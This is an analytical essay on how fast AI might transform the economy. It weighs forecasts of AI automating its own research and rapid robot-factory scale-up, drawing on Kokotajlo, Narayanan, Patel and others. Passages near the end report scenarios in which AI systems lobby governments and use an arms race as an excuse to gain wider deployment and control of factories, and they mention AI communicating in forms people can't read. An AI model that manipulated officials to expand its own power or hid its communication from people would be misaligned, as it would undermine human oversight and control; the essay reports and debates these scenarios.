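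Changing the weights takes an enormous number of examples. Patel cites the programming tool Cursor, whose autocomplete feature learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but learns the same skill for everybody. A single firm can't supply that many examples of how its own staff work.

He describes a possible solution called *on-policy self-distillation*. Suppose a model has worked with an accounts team for a week and still has the whole week in its context window. Developers give a real problem to another copy without that context, and adjust its weights so that its predictions come closer to those of the experienced copy. Nobody has to mark the answers, and the new copy gets a correction at every token instead of a single score at the end. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI system could work with a user for a week and then learn from that week in this way if the user approved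 of the results.

As another way around the problem, a reader of the December essay suggested that even if a company's AI agents each needed a thousand times as many examples as a person does, tens of thousands of copies could collect them at once. That would work for a skill that many firms need, such as bookkeeping, but not for learning how one finance director likes his reports.

Patel and Amodei now disagree less about continual learning than they seem to in their argument. Amodei saw a good chance of solving it by early 2028, and thinks AI could earn trillions of dollars without it. Patel expects a first version soon, although in December he thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

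In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also predicted that in 2030 AI companies would have made a lot of progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, and that he would conclude the models still lacked some other ability. He may well be right, but if he treats every shortfall in revenue as evidence of a missing ability, then nothing can count as evidence of slow diffusion.

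### Company data and tacit knowledge

An AI system can read a firm's records in minutes, but only after someone gives it access. McCrory said on Odd Lots that when businesses build Claude into automated processes, complex tasks require far more background information than simple ones such as summarising a document. The information often exists in the company but sits behind a firewall for historical, technical or regulatory reasons. Clark tells customers to think of AI as thousands of new employees, who may need to see the same data as the chief executive's chief of staff. He admitted to the Odd Lots hosts that this is "completely counterintuitive". Most firms would give that much access to only a few people, usually ones they had known for years.

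Some of the most important information is unwritten. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about this *tacit knowledge*. McCrory said a company needs a way to access it, and its workers need a reason to share it. The insurance handler who knows which garages pad their bills has little reason to explain this to a system that might replace her. Joe Weisenthal, one of the hosts, wondered whether a bank's biggest earners would hoard what they know, since it might be the only thing keeping them employed.

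An AI system that learned a new workplace as well as a good recruit would save firms much of the preparation that McCrory described. But it would still need permission to see the files, and its colleagues would have more reason to withhold what they know as it improved. The economist Kevin Bryan also said on the podcast Empiricrafting that the main limit on AI's value is how well organisations integrate it.

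### Firms built around AI

If established firms are too slow, new ones may take their customers. Clark told Odd Lots that a new generation of factories, not the existing ones, made the most of electricity. He said young organisations are now building themselves around AI in the same way and moving very quickly. Large companies have more data but need "enormous conviction" to get a new technology through their bureaucracy. McCrory called it an open question whether large firms will reorganise in time or newcomers will replace them.

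Patel also suggested that firms run largely by AI might pull ahead because human staff could become hard to fit in. He based this on the *O-ring theory*, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some kinds of work, one bad step ruins the whole product. Suppose a job has ten steps and a person gets each one right 99% of the time, so that about 90% of the finished work is good. If AI takes over nine of the steps but gets each one right only 95% of the time, that share falls to 62%. As Trammell told Patel, citing recent work by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, a firm might then prefer not to automate even those nine steps.

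By the same arithmetic, people would lower the quality of the work once AI became more reliable than they are. If AI gets each step right 99.9% of the time, giving one of the ten steps to the person nearly doubles the share of bad work, from 1% to 1.9%. She would also be slow. Patel imagines production processes in which AI systems think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in a form that people can't read. A firm might then be better off without human staff even if they worked for free.

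Nobody has built anything close to this yet. Trammell pointed out that no product is completely automated if you count the work of suppliers. Even in American computers and electronics, only about half of the value goes to the owners of machines and other capital, and the rest to workers.

New firms also have to enter the market. A newcomer that used AI to handle every motor-insurance claim could undercut its rivals by about 10% at most, because handling claims was only a tenth of costs in the earlier example. It would need a licence and enough capital to pay for accidents before it sold a policy, and then it would have to persuade drivers to switch. If it started with 0.1% of the market and doubled its share every year, it would take nine years to reach half, which would give an established insurer nine years to get its own AI through legal review.

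Customers may also want somebody to hold responsible. Imas told Patel that clients of a law firm need an entity that takes responsibility for the work and a person they can fire. Imas also said that licensing rules will keep lawyers involved for reasons unrelated to their ability. Patel added that a client pays to be sure its company won't go under. A new firm with few assets can't offer much of a guarantee. It can hire a licensed lawyer to sign the documents, but then it can produce only as many documents as the lawyer has time to read.

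Continual learning might even favour large companies. Patel calculates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it is generating more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. If every company had its own version of the weights, a large company could run enough tasks at once to use its version efficiently, but a single user might need over a hundred times as much computing for the same work. Small firms could avoid this if developers could store each company's knowledge in a small add-on to a shared model.

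Better firms don't always drive out worse ones. The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour (2026) observes that highly productive and much less productive firms coexist in the same industries, but adds that AI might make the productivity gap too large for that to continue.

There is little evidence that this has begun. Clark gave no figures for young firms built around AI, and his most concrete example was a new team at Anthropic that studies AI and the rule of law. He had planned to hire both engineers and legal experts, but is hiring only legal experts because Claude can do much of the engineering. Anthropic is not a typical company, and even there AI caused a new bottleneck. Its engineers began submitting eight times as much code, which broke the system that adds code to the company's software, and people had to fix it.

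Newcomers should find it easiest to enter industries such as software, where wages are most of the cost and nobody needs a licence. The economist Luis Garicano told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the share prices of software companies were plummeting because people believed that AI could replace many of their products. Investors may expect new firms to supply the replacements, but they may instead expect customers to write the software themselves with AI.

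## Can AI companies automate their own research before the rest of the economy adapts?

AI companies avoid most of the delays that Anthropic's customers face. Anthropic's own engineers already know what Claude can do, they don't have to negotiate a contract with a supplier, and the company owns the code and data that Claude needs to read. Kokotajlo's main reply to the slow-diffusion argument is that AI companies will use AI for AI research first, and that what banks and hospitals do in the meantime hardly matters.

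### Why slow adoption elsewhere doesn't count against Kokotajlo

He said on Bankless that AI companies would automate coding, which would speed up their research enough for them to build AI systems that can do all of the research. Research would then speed up again and lead to superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that the companies want to automate AI research first, "rather than, say, lawyering", so that they can move faster. Most people would therefore still be doing their jobs in much the same way when the first superintelligent systems appeared.

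This is why Kokotajlo and Narayanan could agree that 2027 would look much like 2025. Evidence against Kokotajlo would have to come from inside the AI companies and show that AI isn't making their research much faster. Outsiders see little of it, and most of what they see comes from companies with a product to sell.

Narayanan answered with the example of the internet. It let people look up in seconds a fact that used to require a trip to the library, he said. But knowledge work did not see the tenfold productivity gain people had expected, because the other steps in the work became the bottleneck. Whether AI research will face similar bottlenecks depends on how many of its steps AI can speed up.

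### The 25-fold estimate

Kokotajlo told Bankless that AI research would go about 25 times faster once AI systems were slightly better at it than the best people. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sets out the calculation. The figure covers only progress in software, meaning the methods and data that turn computing power into capable AI. One week of research with AI would achieve as much as 25 weeks without it, given the same computing power for training.

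Imagine that all of a company's researchers start working 30 times as fast, but the company has no more chips than before. For each day's worth of work, a researcher now has a thirtieth of the computing power. If this shortage halved what she achieved in a day's worth of work, research would go

30 × 0.5 = 15 times as fast.

If it cut her achievement to a tenth, research would go only three times as fast.

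Kokotajlo and Lifland based the real penalty on an informal Slack poll, in which six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60% of normal speed, with a range of 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40% because research at the leading companies needs more computing power than the respondents' work. They then estimated that a thirtieth of the computing power would slow work to 22% of normal speed, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7.

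That adjustment matters a lot, because extrapolating from 60% instead of 40% would give a speed-up of about 14, and from the lowest answer, about 3. Bankless listeners heard only that the poll was of "researchers at companies", so they couldn't have known how few people answered it.

They may also have thought that this step produced the whole 25-fold figure. To get from 7 to 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland made three more guesses. The company would have 30 times as many AI researchers as it used to have human ones, which they thought would triple its speed. All of them would be as good as the best person, which adds a factor of 2.5. But copies of one system share the same blind spots, which costs roughly half the gain:

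7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26.

They gave a 90% range of 8 to 139.

To get the factor of 2.5, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Since a real company already employs some of its best researchers, they counted half of this effect by taking the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5.

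A second method gave almost the same result. In an earlier survey, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster overall progress would be with 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times as fast and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this, because software accounts for only about half of current progress, then multiplied by 2.5 for skill. They were surprised that the two methods agreed, but both use the 2.5 from the same eight friends, so an error there would affect both. A third method gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high.

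In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Some judgement is unavoidable, since nobody has ever run a company like this. Still, 25 is a guess supported by a few small polls, and the five employees' average estimate of fivefold deserves to be taken at least as seriously.

### From 25-fold to superintelligence in a year

Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated how long people would need for each step if they worked without AI and with no increase in training compute. (Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best person at every cognitive task, a higher bar than the one Kokotajlo gave Bankless.)

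| Step | Time for people alone | Speed-up during the step | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an AI that codes better than the best person to one that does all AI research better | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| To an AI vastly better at research than any person | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

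The times in the second column grow because of diminishing returns, with each step harder than the last. In the forecast, AI does in about a year what would take people more than a century, because the speed-up grows faster than the difficulty. If the speed-up stopped at 25, the last two steps would take about four and a half years instead of a few months. If it never got past 5, all three steps would take almost 24 years. The one-year forecast therefore depends on the much larger speed-ups at the end, for which there is even less evidence than for speed-ups of up to 25.

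Kokotajlo defends them by pointing to the spread of human ability. He told Bankless that the best researchers produce orders of magnitude more scientific progress than typical ones. If people were close to the limit of what is possible, he would expect the best to bunch together just below it. This is a reasonable argument that AI could do better than the best person, but it gives little idea of how much better. The forecast's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

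Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes how AI might achieve a 2,500-fold speed-up. AI could choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run them with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Any one of these gains would be remarkable, and the speed-up would require all four together.

### Amdahl's law

Amodei gave Patel a much smaller figure for the AI systems that Anthropic was already using. In February 2026 he told Patel that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with about 5% six months earlier. He expected the gain to keep growing like a snowball, but he also mentioned *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering. It says that speeding up one part of a process saves only the time that this part used to take:

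overall speed-up = 1 / (share not sped up + share sped up ÷ its speed-up).

If coding takes a fifth of the time in a research project and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.18 times as fast (1 / (0.8 + 0.05)). An engineer who says AI has quadrupled her output can therefore be right while her company's research has sped up by less than a fifth. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only 1.25 times as fast. For a 25-fold speed-up, the parts AI couldn't help with would have to be no more than 4% of the original time.

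Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman AI coders would write code about 100 times as fast but make research only five times as fast, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide which ones to try. Part of the fivefold gain would come from using chips better. A company now divides its chips among several teams, partly because any one team would leave them idle while it wrote code. If writing the code took minutes, the company could give all its chips to its most important project for a while. AI could also check experiments for bugs before they started and stop those that were clearly failing.

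Experiments use most of the computing power that AI companies devote to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of its models, and the rest on experiments. Choosing experiments better could save a lot of that computing power, which supports Kokotajlo. But if the experiments are necessary, a million AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. How well extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power is probably the most important unknown in the argument. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who helped write the paper, had earlier tried to measure this, but their results were inconclusive.

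Patel also questioned Amodei's figure by asking why, if better coding models speed up research so much, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep overtaking one another instead of one pulling away. Amodei replied that a 5% gain is too small to notice, and that the effect was only now starting to matter. He added that some competitors also use Anthropic's models, which would spread the benefit.

Patel also mentioned a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it sees the results in its new models every few months. This is some evidence that the tools help, but not enough to tell a 15% gain from a 5% one, because the company can't see how fast it would have gone without them. If the gain tripled every six months, research would be going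 about two and a half times as fast by early 2027. But that rate is based on two rough guesses, which are too few to establish a trend, and Amodei himself described slower growth, from 10% to 20%, 25% and 40%.

### When research speeds itself up

Even a large speed-up doesn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, despite being harder to find.

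Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest model of this. Once AI does all the research, algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The outcome then depends on how much progress the extra research effort buys. Say that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

- If a doubling of research effort yields two doublings of efficiency, the second doubling takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. Each is quicker than the last, and in the mathematics infinitely many of them fit into less than three and a half years.
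- If it yields exactly one doubling, every doubling takes a year.
- If it yields only half a doubling, the second takes two years and the third takes four, so progress fizzles out.

Economists can estimate this return by comparing past growth in algorithmic efficiency with past growth in research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software has probably improved faster than the effort behind it has grown, which would mean acceleration. But the past may be a poor guide. The title of Epoch AI's piece suggests that Trammell's point that only so much research can happen at once applies here too.

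Davidson, Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek (2026) add more loops to this model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their economy has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive, as in Korinek's example of software and chips. It also has an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these loops exceeds the rate at which ideas get harder to find. A loop that is too weak to cause explosive growth on its own can therefore still help push the total over the threshold.

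In a simple simulation based on recent trends, they assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this conclusion if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Six years is very fast compared with electrification, but much longer than the year or so that Kokotajlo allows for reaching superintelligence.

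The loops most likely to sustain acceleration also depend on the outside world. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, which draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. It gives about 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. Only software improvements can take effect almost immediately, because chip-makers have to build factories and train people to run them. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the software loop being strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, since the other loops would give the rest of the economy more time to adapt.

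Slow adoption can also hold back the companies' research by reducing the revenue that helps pay for chips. The effect has been limited so far because investors supply most of the money. They presumably do so because they expect customers later, so several years of disappointing sales would make them invest less. Local opposition has a more direct effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

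### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress had become self-sustaining by September 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to raise the score by one point, and they assume that this takes about 15% more research effort. Progress therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

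The actual gain appears to be smaller. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff said Claude had made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefits of AI coding tools were still uncertain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold over the same period would have required a more than ninefold gain.

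Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would amount to only about 4% a point. Research effort also depends on chips as well as researchers' productivity.

The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has more recently estimated that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% gain. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that effort is now growing faster than they assumed, because OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding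 had grown a hundredfold in six months. They conclude that the loop is getting stronger but isn't self-sustaining yet, though the second claim is much less certain than the first.

Forecasters had been sceptical a year earlier. With the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) surveyed 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Cunningham and colleagues report that the experts gave median odds of 20% that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters 8%. Clark said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system that could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are closer than they look, because an AI system could do all the research and still have too few chips to speed up progress that much.

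### What the companies reported in 2026

According to Anthropic figures reported by Cunningham and colleagues, the number of lines of code each of the company's engineers merged per day rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This figure doesn't measure the quality of the code or the speed of research. Even if programming had become eight times as fast, a project that used to spend a fifth of its time on programming would go only about 1.2 times as fast.

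Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate than coding, but there are signs of progress here too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In their survey of companies' own tests, AI systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but usually fail at complex debugging.

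Studies from outside the companies are mixed as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite one by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2025), in which AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's. They also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra (2026), who studied four attempts to have AI do research on its own and found weaknesses both in taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing, and in carrying out the work. Four attempts are a very small sample, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think that carrying out experiments is easier to automate than choosing them, so weaknesses in execution would suggest that AI hadn't yet reached even the first of their milestones.

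### Better at AI research, or better at everything?

Even if the companies automate their research, the resulting AI might be less useful to an insurer or a hospital than Kokotajlo expects. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help with AI research, from the *broad* ones that matter to the wider economy. A program can measure within hours whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI can practise on such problems with little human help, but nobody can check a hospital's reorganisation that quickly. AI research, programming and parts of mathematics could therefore accelerate while AI remained mediocre in most other jobs.

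AI research might accelerate only for a while. If training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI eliminates the computing power needed for one of them, the total only halves. After that, progress depends on the other process. Some algorithms also have a natural limit. One that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for these reasons, and a company in the middle of one could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

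Kokotajlo expects automated research to close the gap between narrow and broad abilities. He told 80,000 Hours that it would produce the "paradigm shifts" that others think AI still needs, including systems that learn on the job from as little data as a person. Such systems would remove the limitation that Patel complains about, and much of the one that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, that AI can learn some things only through slow use in the real world. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a system built to improve test scores might discover such a learning method by accident, but they think AI researchers may be better at measurable improvements than at major breakthroughs.

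## How fast could superintelligent AI rebuild the physical economy?

If automated research led to superintelligence, it would at first be software in a few data centres, and the world's factories, mines and power stations would not yet have changed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that real-world bottlenecks start to matter at this point. The companies would want robots, whether to make money, repair roads or keep ahead of China, and he expects a fully automated economy about a year later.

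He uses the phrase more narrowly than it sounds. He asked Patel to imagine enough automated factories, mines and vehicles to keep running and expanding even if every human died. Such an economy must be able to make its own chips and robots, but it needn't have replaced every hairdresser and bank clerk. His predicted year could therefore be right even if many people still had jobs then.

### Three years divided by three

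Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, went through the calculation with Kokotajlo in Patel's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They had looked for the fastest factory conversion in history and settled on American bombers in the Second World War. About three years passed between the decision to build them and the point at which factories turned out a bomber an hour. Alexander called the effort "a comedy of errors", and thought superintelligent managers could do it three times as fast:

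3 years ÷ 3 = 1 year.

By then, they estimated, factories would be making a million robots a month.

Kokotajlo has used other divisors. He gave Bankless a range of three to five and 80,000 Hours a guess of five, which would cut the three years to about seven months. But even with no speed-up, the same reasoning gives three years, far less than Narayanan's decades, so most of the gap between their estimates comes from Kokotajlo's use of a war as his starting point, and little of it from the divisor.

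Kokotajlo justifies the divisor by comparing companies. He thinks SpaceX makes progress about five times as fast as Boeing and, as with researchers, he infers from the wide gap that nobody is near the limit. He also argues that Elon Musk might be twice as fast as other leading industrialists, so a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. Alexander suggests that the AI could achieve this through closer supervision. A rocket has perhaps 10,000 parts and Musk can chase the people responsible for only a few of them, but a separate copy of the AI could supervise each part full-time.

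That would help where work is late because nobody is paying attention to it, but it would do less for physical processes such as concrete setting. Boeing in recent years is also too low a baseline for the comparison. American industry in 1942 set a much higher standard, with Ford and General Motors putting some of their best people on war production. If those people were already working at something like SpaceX's pace, only the last step of the argument applies, and a factor of two gives 18 months.

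### Checking the wartime figures

American factories built roughly 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled every year on average. Ford began building its Willow Run plant in Michigan in 1941, and the plant reached a bomber an hour in 1944. Alexander's three years are therefore about right, but "conversion" is the wrong word, since Ford built the plant on farmland. Another company had already designed and flown the bomber, so the three years include very little invention.

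Robots are a harder product to find figures for, and the best recent attempt is by two researchers at Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They assume ordinary human managers throughout. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and would be making about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. A million a month is 12 million a year, or 60 times as many. In the war, American output of fighter planes multiplied by 2.8 each year. At that rate, a 60-fold increase takes

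log 60 ÷ log 2.8 ≈ 4 years.

Dividing by three gives 16 months and dividing by five gives less than 10, so Kokotajlo's figure of one year follows from his assumptions. But fitting three years of such growth into one means multiplying output by 22. The fastest case Denain and Rivière found was American synthetic rubber, whose output multiplied by 4.65 a year and still took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry.

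Their own projection is slower. If demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest constraint is the supply of reducers, precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current production is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, though suppliers might expand it ten- to thirtyfold if they rushed. So human managers might get most of the way to Kokotajlo's target in three years, whereas his one-year timeline depends on superintelligence.

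The target is vague about what counts as a robot. Factories already make 33 million wheeled robots a year, but most are vacuum cleaners, which nobody expects to transform the economy. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he had in mind a mix of humanoids, mining and construction robots, self-driving vehicles and factory machines.

He also cited the war in Ukraine, which he guessed had raised the country's drone production from a few hundred a year to several million. But a small drone is about the easiest robot to make, and Ukrainians began making them in workshops, without proper factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that the war raised the growth of worldwide production of such drones only from 11% a year to 32%.

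A bigger problem with using any war as a model is that a country at war makes more of some things by making less of others. American car makers stopped producing cars for civilians in 1942. The country's total output less than doubled between 1939 and 1944, and part of that growth came from employing people who had been out of work at the start. The wartime record is good evidence that a government can redirect industry within a few years, but weaker evidence about building a self-sufficient economy. Besides robots, such an economy needs chip plants, mines and power stations, which converted car factories don't supply.

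### Car factories, coached workers and the desert

Buying the car factories would probably be the easy part. Alexander pointed out to Patel that OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined. Humanoids also use much the same materials as cars. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced $30-an-hour labor around the clock. That leaves out electricity, repairs and the cost of the AI, and assumes the robot works as fast as a person, but even a one-year payback would attract many investors. Kokotajlo therefore expects a rush to build robots even without a race against China.

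A car plant can change over fairly quickly. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full refit in the United States takes 6 to 10 months. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. Reaching full output can take much longer. Willow Run completed its first bombers in 1942 but didn't reach one an hour until 1944.

Until there are enough robots, people would do the manual work. Kokotajlo imagines hiring people who know nothing about construction, with a superintelligence watching through each worker's phone and telling them which part goes where. *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper on how AI might expand physical production, argues that directing human workers this way could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The United States has about 160 million people in work, so finding enough workers shouldn't be hard. Denain and Rivière estimate that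 making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, some 40,000 people to build them and at most 120,000 to run them.

Kokotajlo and Alexander also expect governments to create *special economic zones*, areas (in deserts, for example) where most regulations don't apply, and to bus workers in. Alexander compared them to wartime plants where builders put up the workers' housing and the factory at the same time. The zones may matter more than the superintelligence. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China when money isn't a constraint and two years or more in most Western countries, so an American zone that matched Chinese speed would save over a year without AI. But some of that gap must come from experienced builders and nearby suppliers, which a government can't create by waiving rules.

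### What grass can and can't prove

Once robots build robots, each new robot could help make more, speeding up growth. The world's robot count last took six years to double. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that with present-day hardware and plenty of AI to do the thinking, the number of self-replicating robots might double in about a year, rather than a month or a decade.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there are much faster examples in nature. Grass doubles in a few weeks with sunlight and a little water, and algae double in a few hours, so he argued that a robot economy could in principle do the same. He rightly called this an upper bound. The examples rebut the claim that the laws of physics forbid such growth, but they give almost no indication of how fast the first robot factories would grow. Grass makes more grass from what is in the air and soil, while a robot needs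 copper, magnets and chips, each produced in a different kind of facility. An economy that doubled every three weeks would be more than 100,000 times as large after a year, and Kokotajlo doesn't forecast anything like that for the first year. He expects a wartime pace at the beginning, then faster doubling as robots replace people and better robots replace the early ones.

Starting from 12 million robots and doubling every year, a robot workforce would take nearly four years to match the American workforce if the robots worked human hours, and a little under two if they worked around the clock.

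### The surgeon and the hospital

Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo how much lobbyists, regulations and people's slowness to learn would delay all this. "Enormously," he said. "That's why it takes a whole year." People overcame all sorts of bottlenecks in the wartime effort too, so in his view the three years already include the delays. He had looked into several minerals that critics suggested might run out, and found none scarce enough to change his conclusion.

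This is a reasonable answer for physical shortages. But the three years include only the political delays of a country at war, whose government could tell companies what to make. Anyone who expects peacetime politics in 2028 has to add the extra delay to the three years.

On Bankless, Narayanan doubted that making a worker faster makes the economy faster. He said one surgeon may operate much faster than another, but surgery is only a small part of a hospital's work, so the hospital as a whole hardly speeds up. He made the same point using the example of internet search.

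Kokotajlo replied that he was comparing whole processes. SpaceX's lead over Boeing already accounts for the time it spends designing and testing a rocket, buying equipment and fixing an assembly line that doesn't work the first time. When one method doesn't work, he argued, a clever enough manager can look for another.

This answers the surgeon example, but it doesn't show that another fivefold gain is possible. Suppose Boeing takes five years to finish a project and SpaceX takes one, but SpaceX spends six months of that year waiting for suppliers and licences. A superintelligence that did SpaceX's own work instantly would only halve the time. Kokotajlo also accepted that the gains vary by field. He guessed that the world's best plumber might be only twice as fast as an ordinary one, and building factories involves a lot of plumbing.

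### Capability is not power

Narayanan regards a war footing as a political choice. He distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, meaning what people permit it to do, such as hold legal authority, own wealth or run a factory unsupervised. He told Bankless that if a country ever puts AI in charge of its factories, "we've already lost", whether or not a catastrophe follows.

Narayanan expects ordinary institutions to withhold that power, because banks, hospitals, law firms and government agencies decide how they use AI and must answer for its mistakes. Air Canada had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information, even though this was among the most harmless uses of AI. He thinks most organisations would gain only a little efficiency by removing human oversight, and would decide the gain wasn't worth it.

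Kokotajlo granted that capability and power are separable in principle, but he expected the company that has superintelligence to tell the government that China is about to use its own AI everywhere, and ask for permission to do the same. He imagined Narayanan writing newspaper articles in 2028 against handing over the factories, and the president and other powerful people shouting him down. The AI systems might even do the lobbying, since by definition they would be better at it than the best lobbyists. In *AI 2027*, the AI uses the race as an excuse to get people to deploy it more widely, and they agree easily because they already wanted to.

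The caution that Narayanan describes in hospitals and law firms wouldn't be much of an obstacle to this plan, because an AI company could buy car factories and build in the desert without those institutions changing how they work. It would still need land, electricity and a government willing to waive the rules, and Narayanan's argument is stronger there. He pointed out that a government can prevent special economic zones and subsidies simply by not creating them. Kokotajlo conceded that if the government refused, the transformation would take more than a year and be much more gradual.

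So the one-year forecast depends on politics as much as on machines. President Trump's promise in 2026 never to stifle AI supports Kokotajlo's view, but the pause on grid approvals in Texas that year supports Narayanan's.

Narayanan also worried that predicting an arms race helps cause one. Kokotajlo took this seriously and said that if he regrets *AI 2027* on his deathbed, this will probably be why. He published it anyway because he thinks the companies would make the same argument to the president regardless, and he would rather the public heard it early. He has little hope of stopping the process once superintelligence exists.

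### Patel's doubts about science

People already know how to make cars and bombers. Patel asked Alexander and Kokotajlo whether superintelligence could also invent new technologies quickly, which he doubted. Engineers built steam engines before anyone understood thermodynamics, and deep learning became practical only after companies had developed powerful graphics chips for video games. He suspected that progress depends on the whole economy advancing together, with many people trying things for unrelated reasons.

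His best example was a cure for cancer. If the cure depended on simulating a living cell, which takes enormous computing power, a million superintelligences in the 1960s would first have had to invent modern chips and then work through forty years of manufacturing improvements. Alexander answered that there is probably more than one way to cure cancer, and that the AI would look for the one with the fewest obstacles. With a million robots a month, it could also run a great many experiments.

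Kokotajlo agreed that superintelligence would need practical experience. He doesn't expect it to work out nanotechnology by pure thought and order the parts from a laboratory. He does expect it to learn faster than people, because there would be about a million copies, each thinking perhaps 50 times as fast as a person and learning more from every experiment. Learning more from each experiment matters most if experiments are the bottleneck, since faster thinking doesn't make a cell culture grow any faster.

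Alexander offered China's growth after Deng and the rise of SpaceX as cases of people moving faster than anyone had expected. Patel thought both examples weakened Alexander's argument. China could copy Western technology, whereas the AI "cannot just copy nanobots from aliens". SpaceX took two decades of failed tests and surprises to get from a small rocket to a very large one, even though engineers had been building rockets for most of a century.

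He then compared the problem to that of a Roman emperor who has heard of the Industrial Revolution and wants one. The emperor might know that he needs machines but have no idea what to do next. Kokotajlo liked the analogy. Getting from Rome to the steam engine took nearly 2,000 years, and he wondered whether people sent back from the present could do it in 200 years, or 20. He thought a superintelligence would do better than they would, because it needs less practice to learn the same lesson. Patel would rather have sent people who knew the history.

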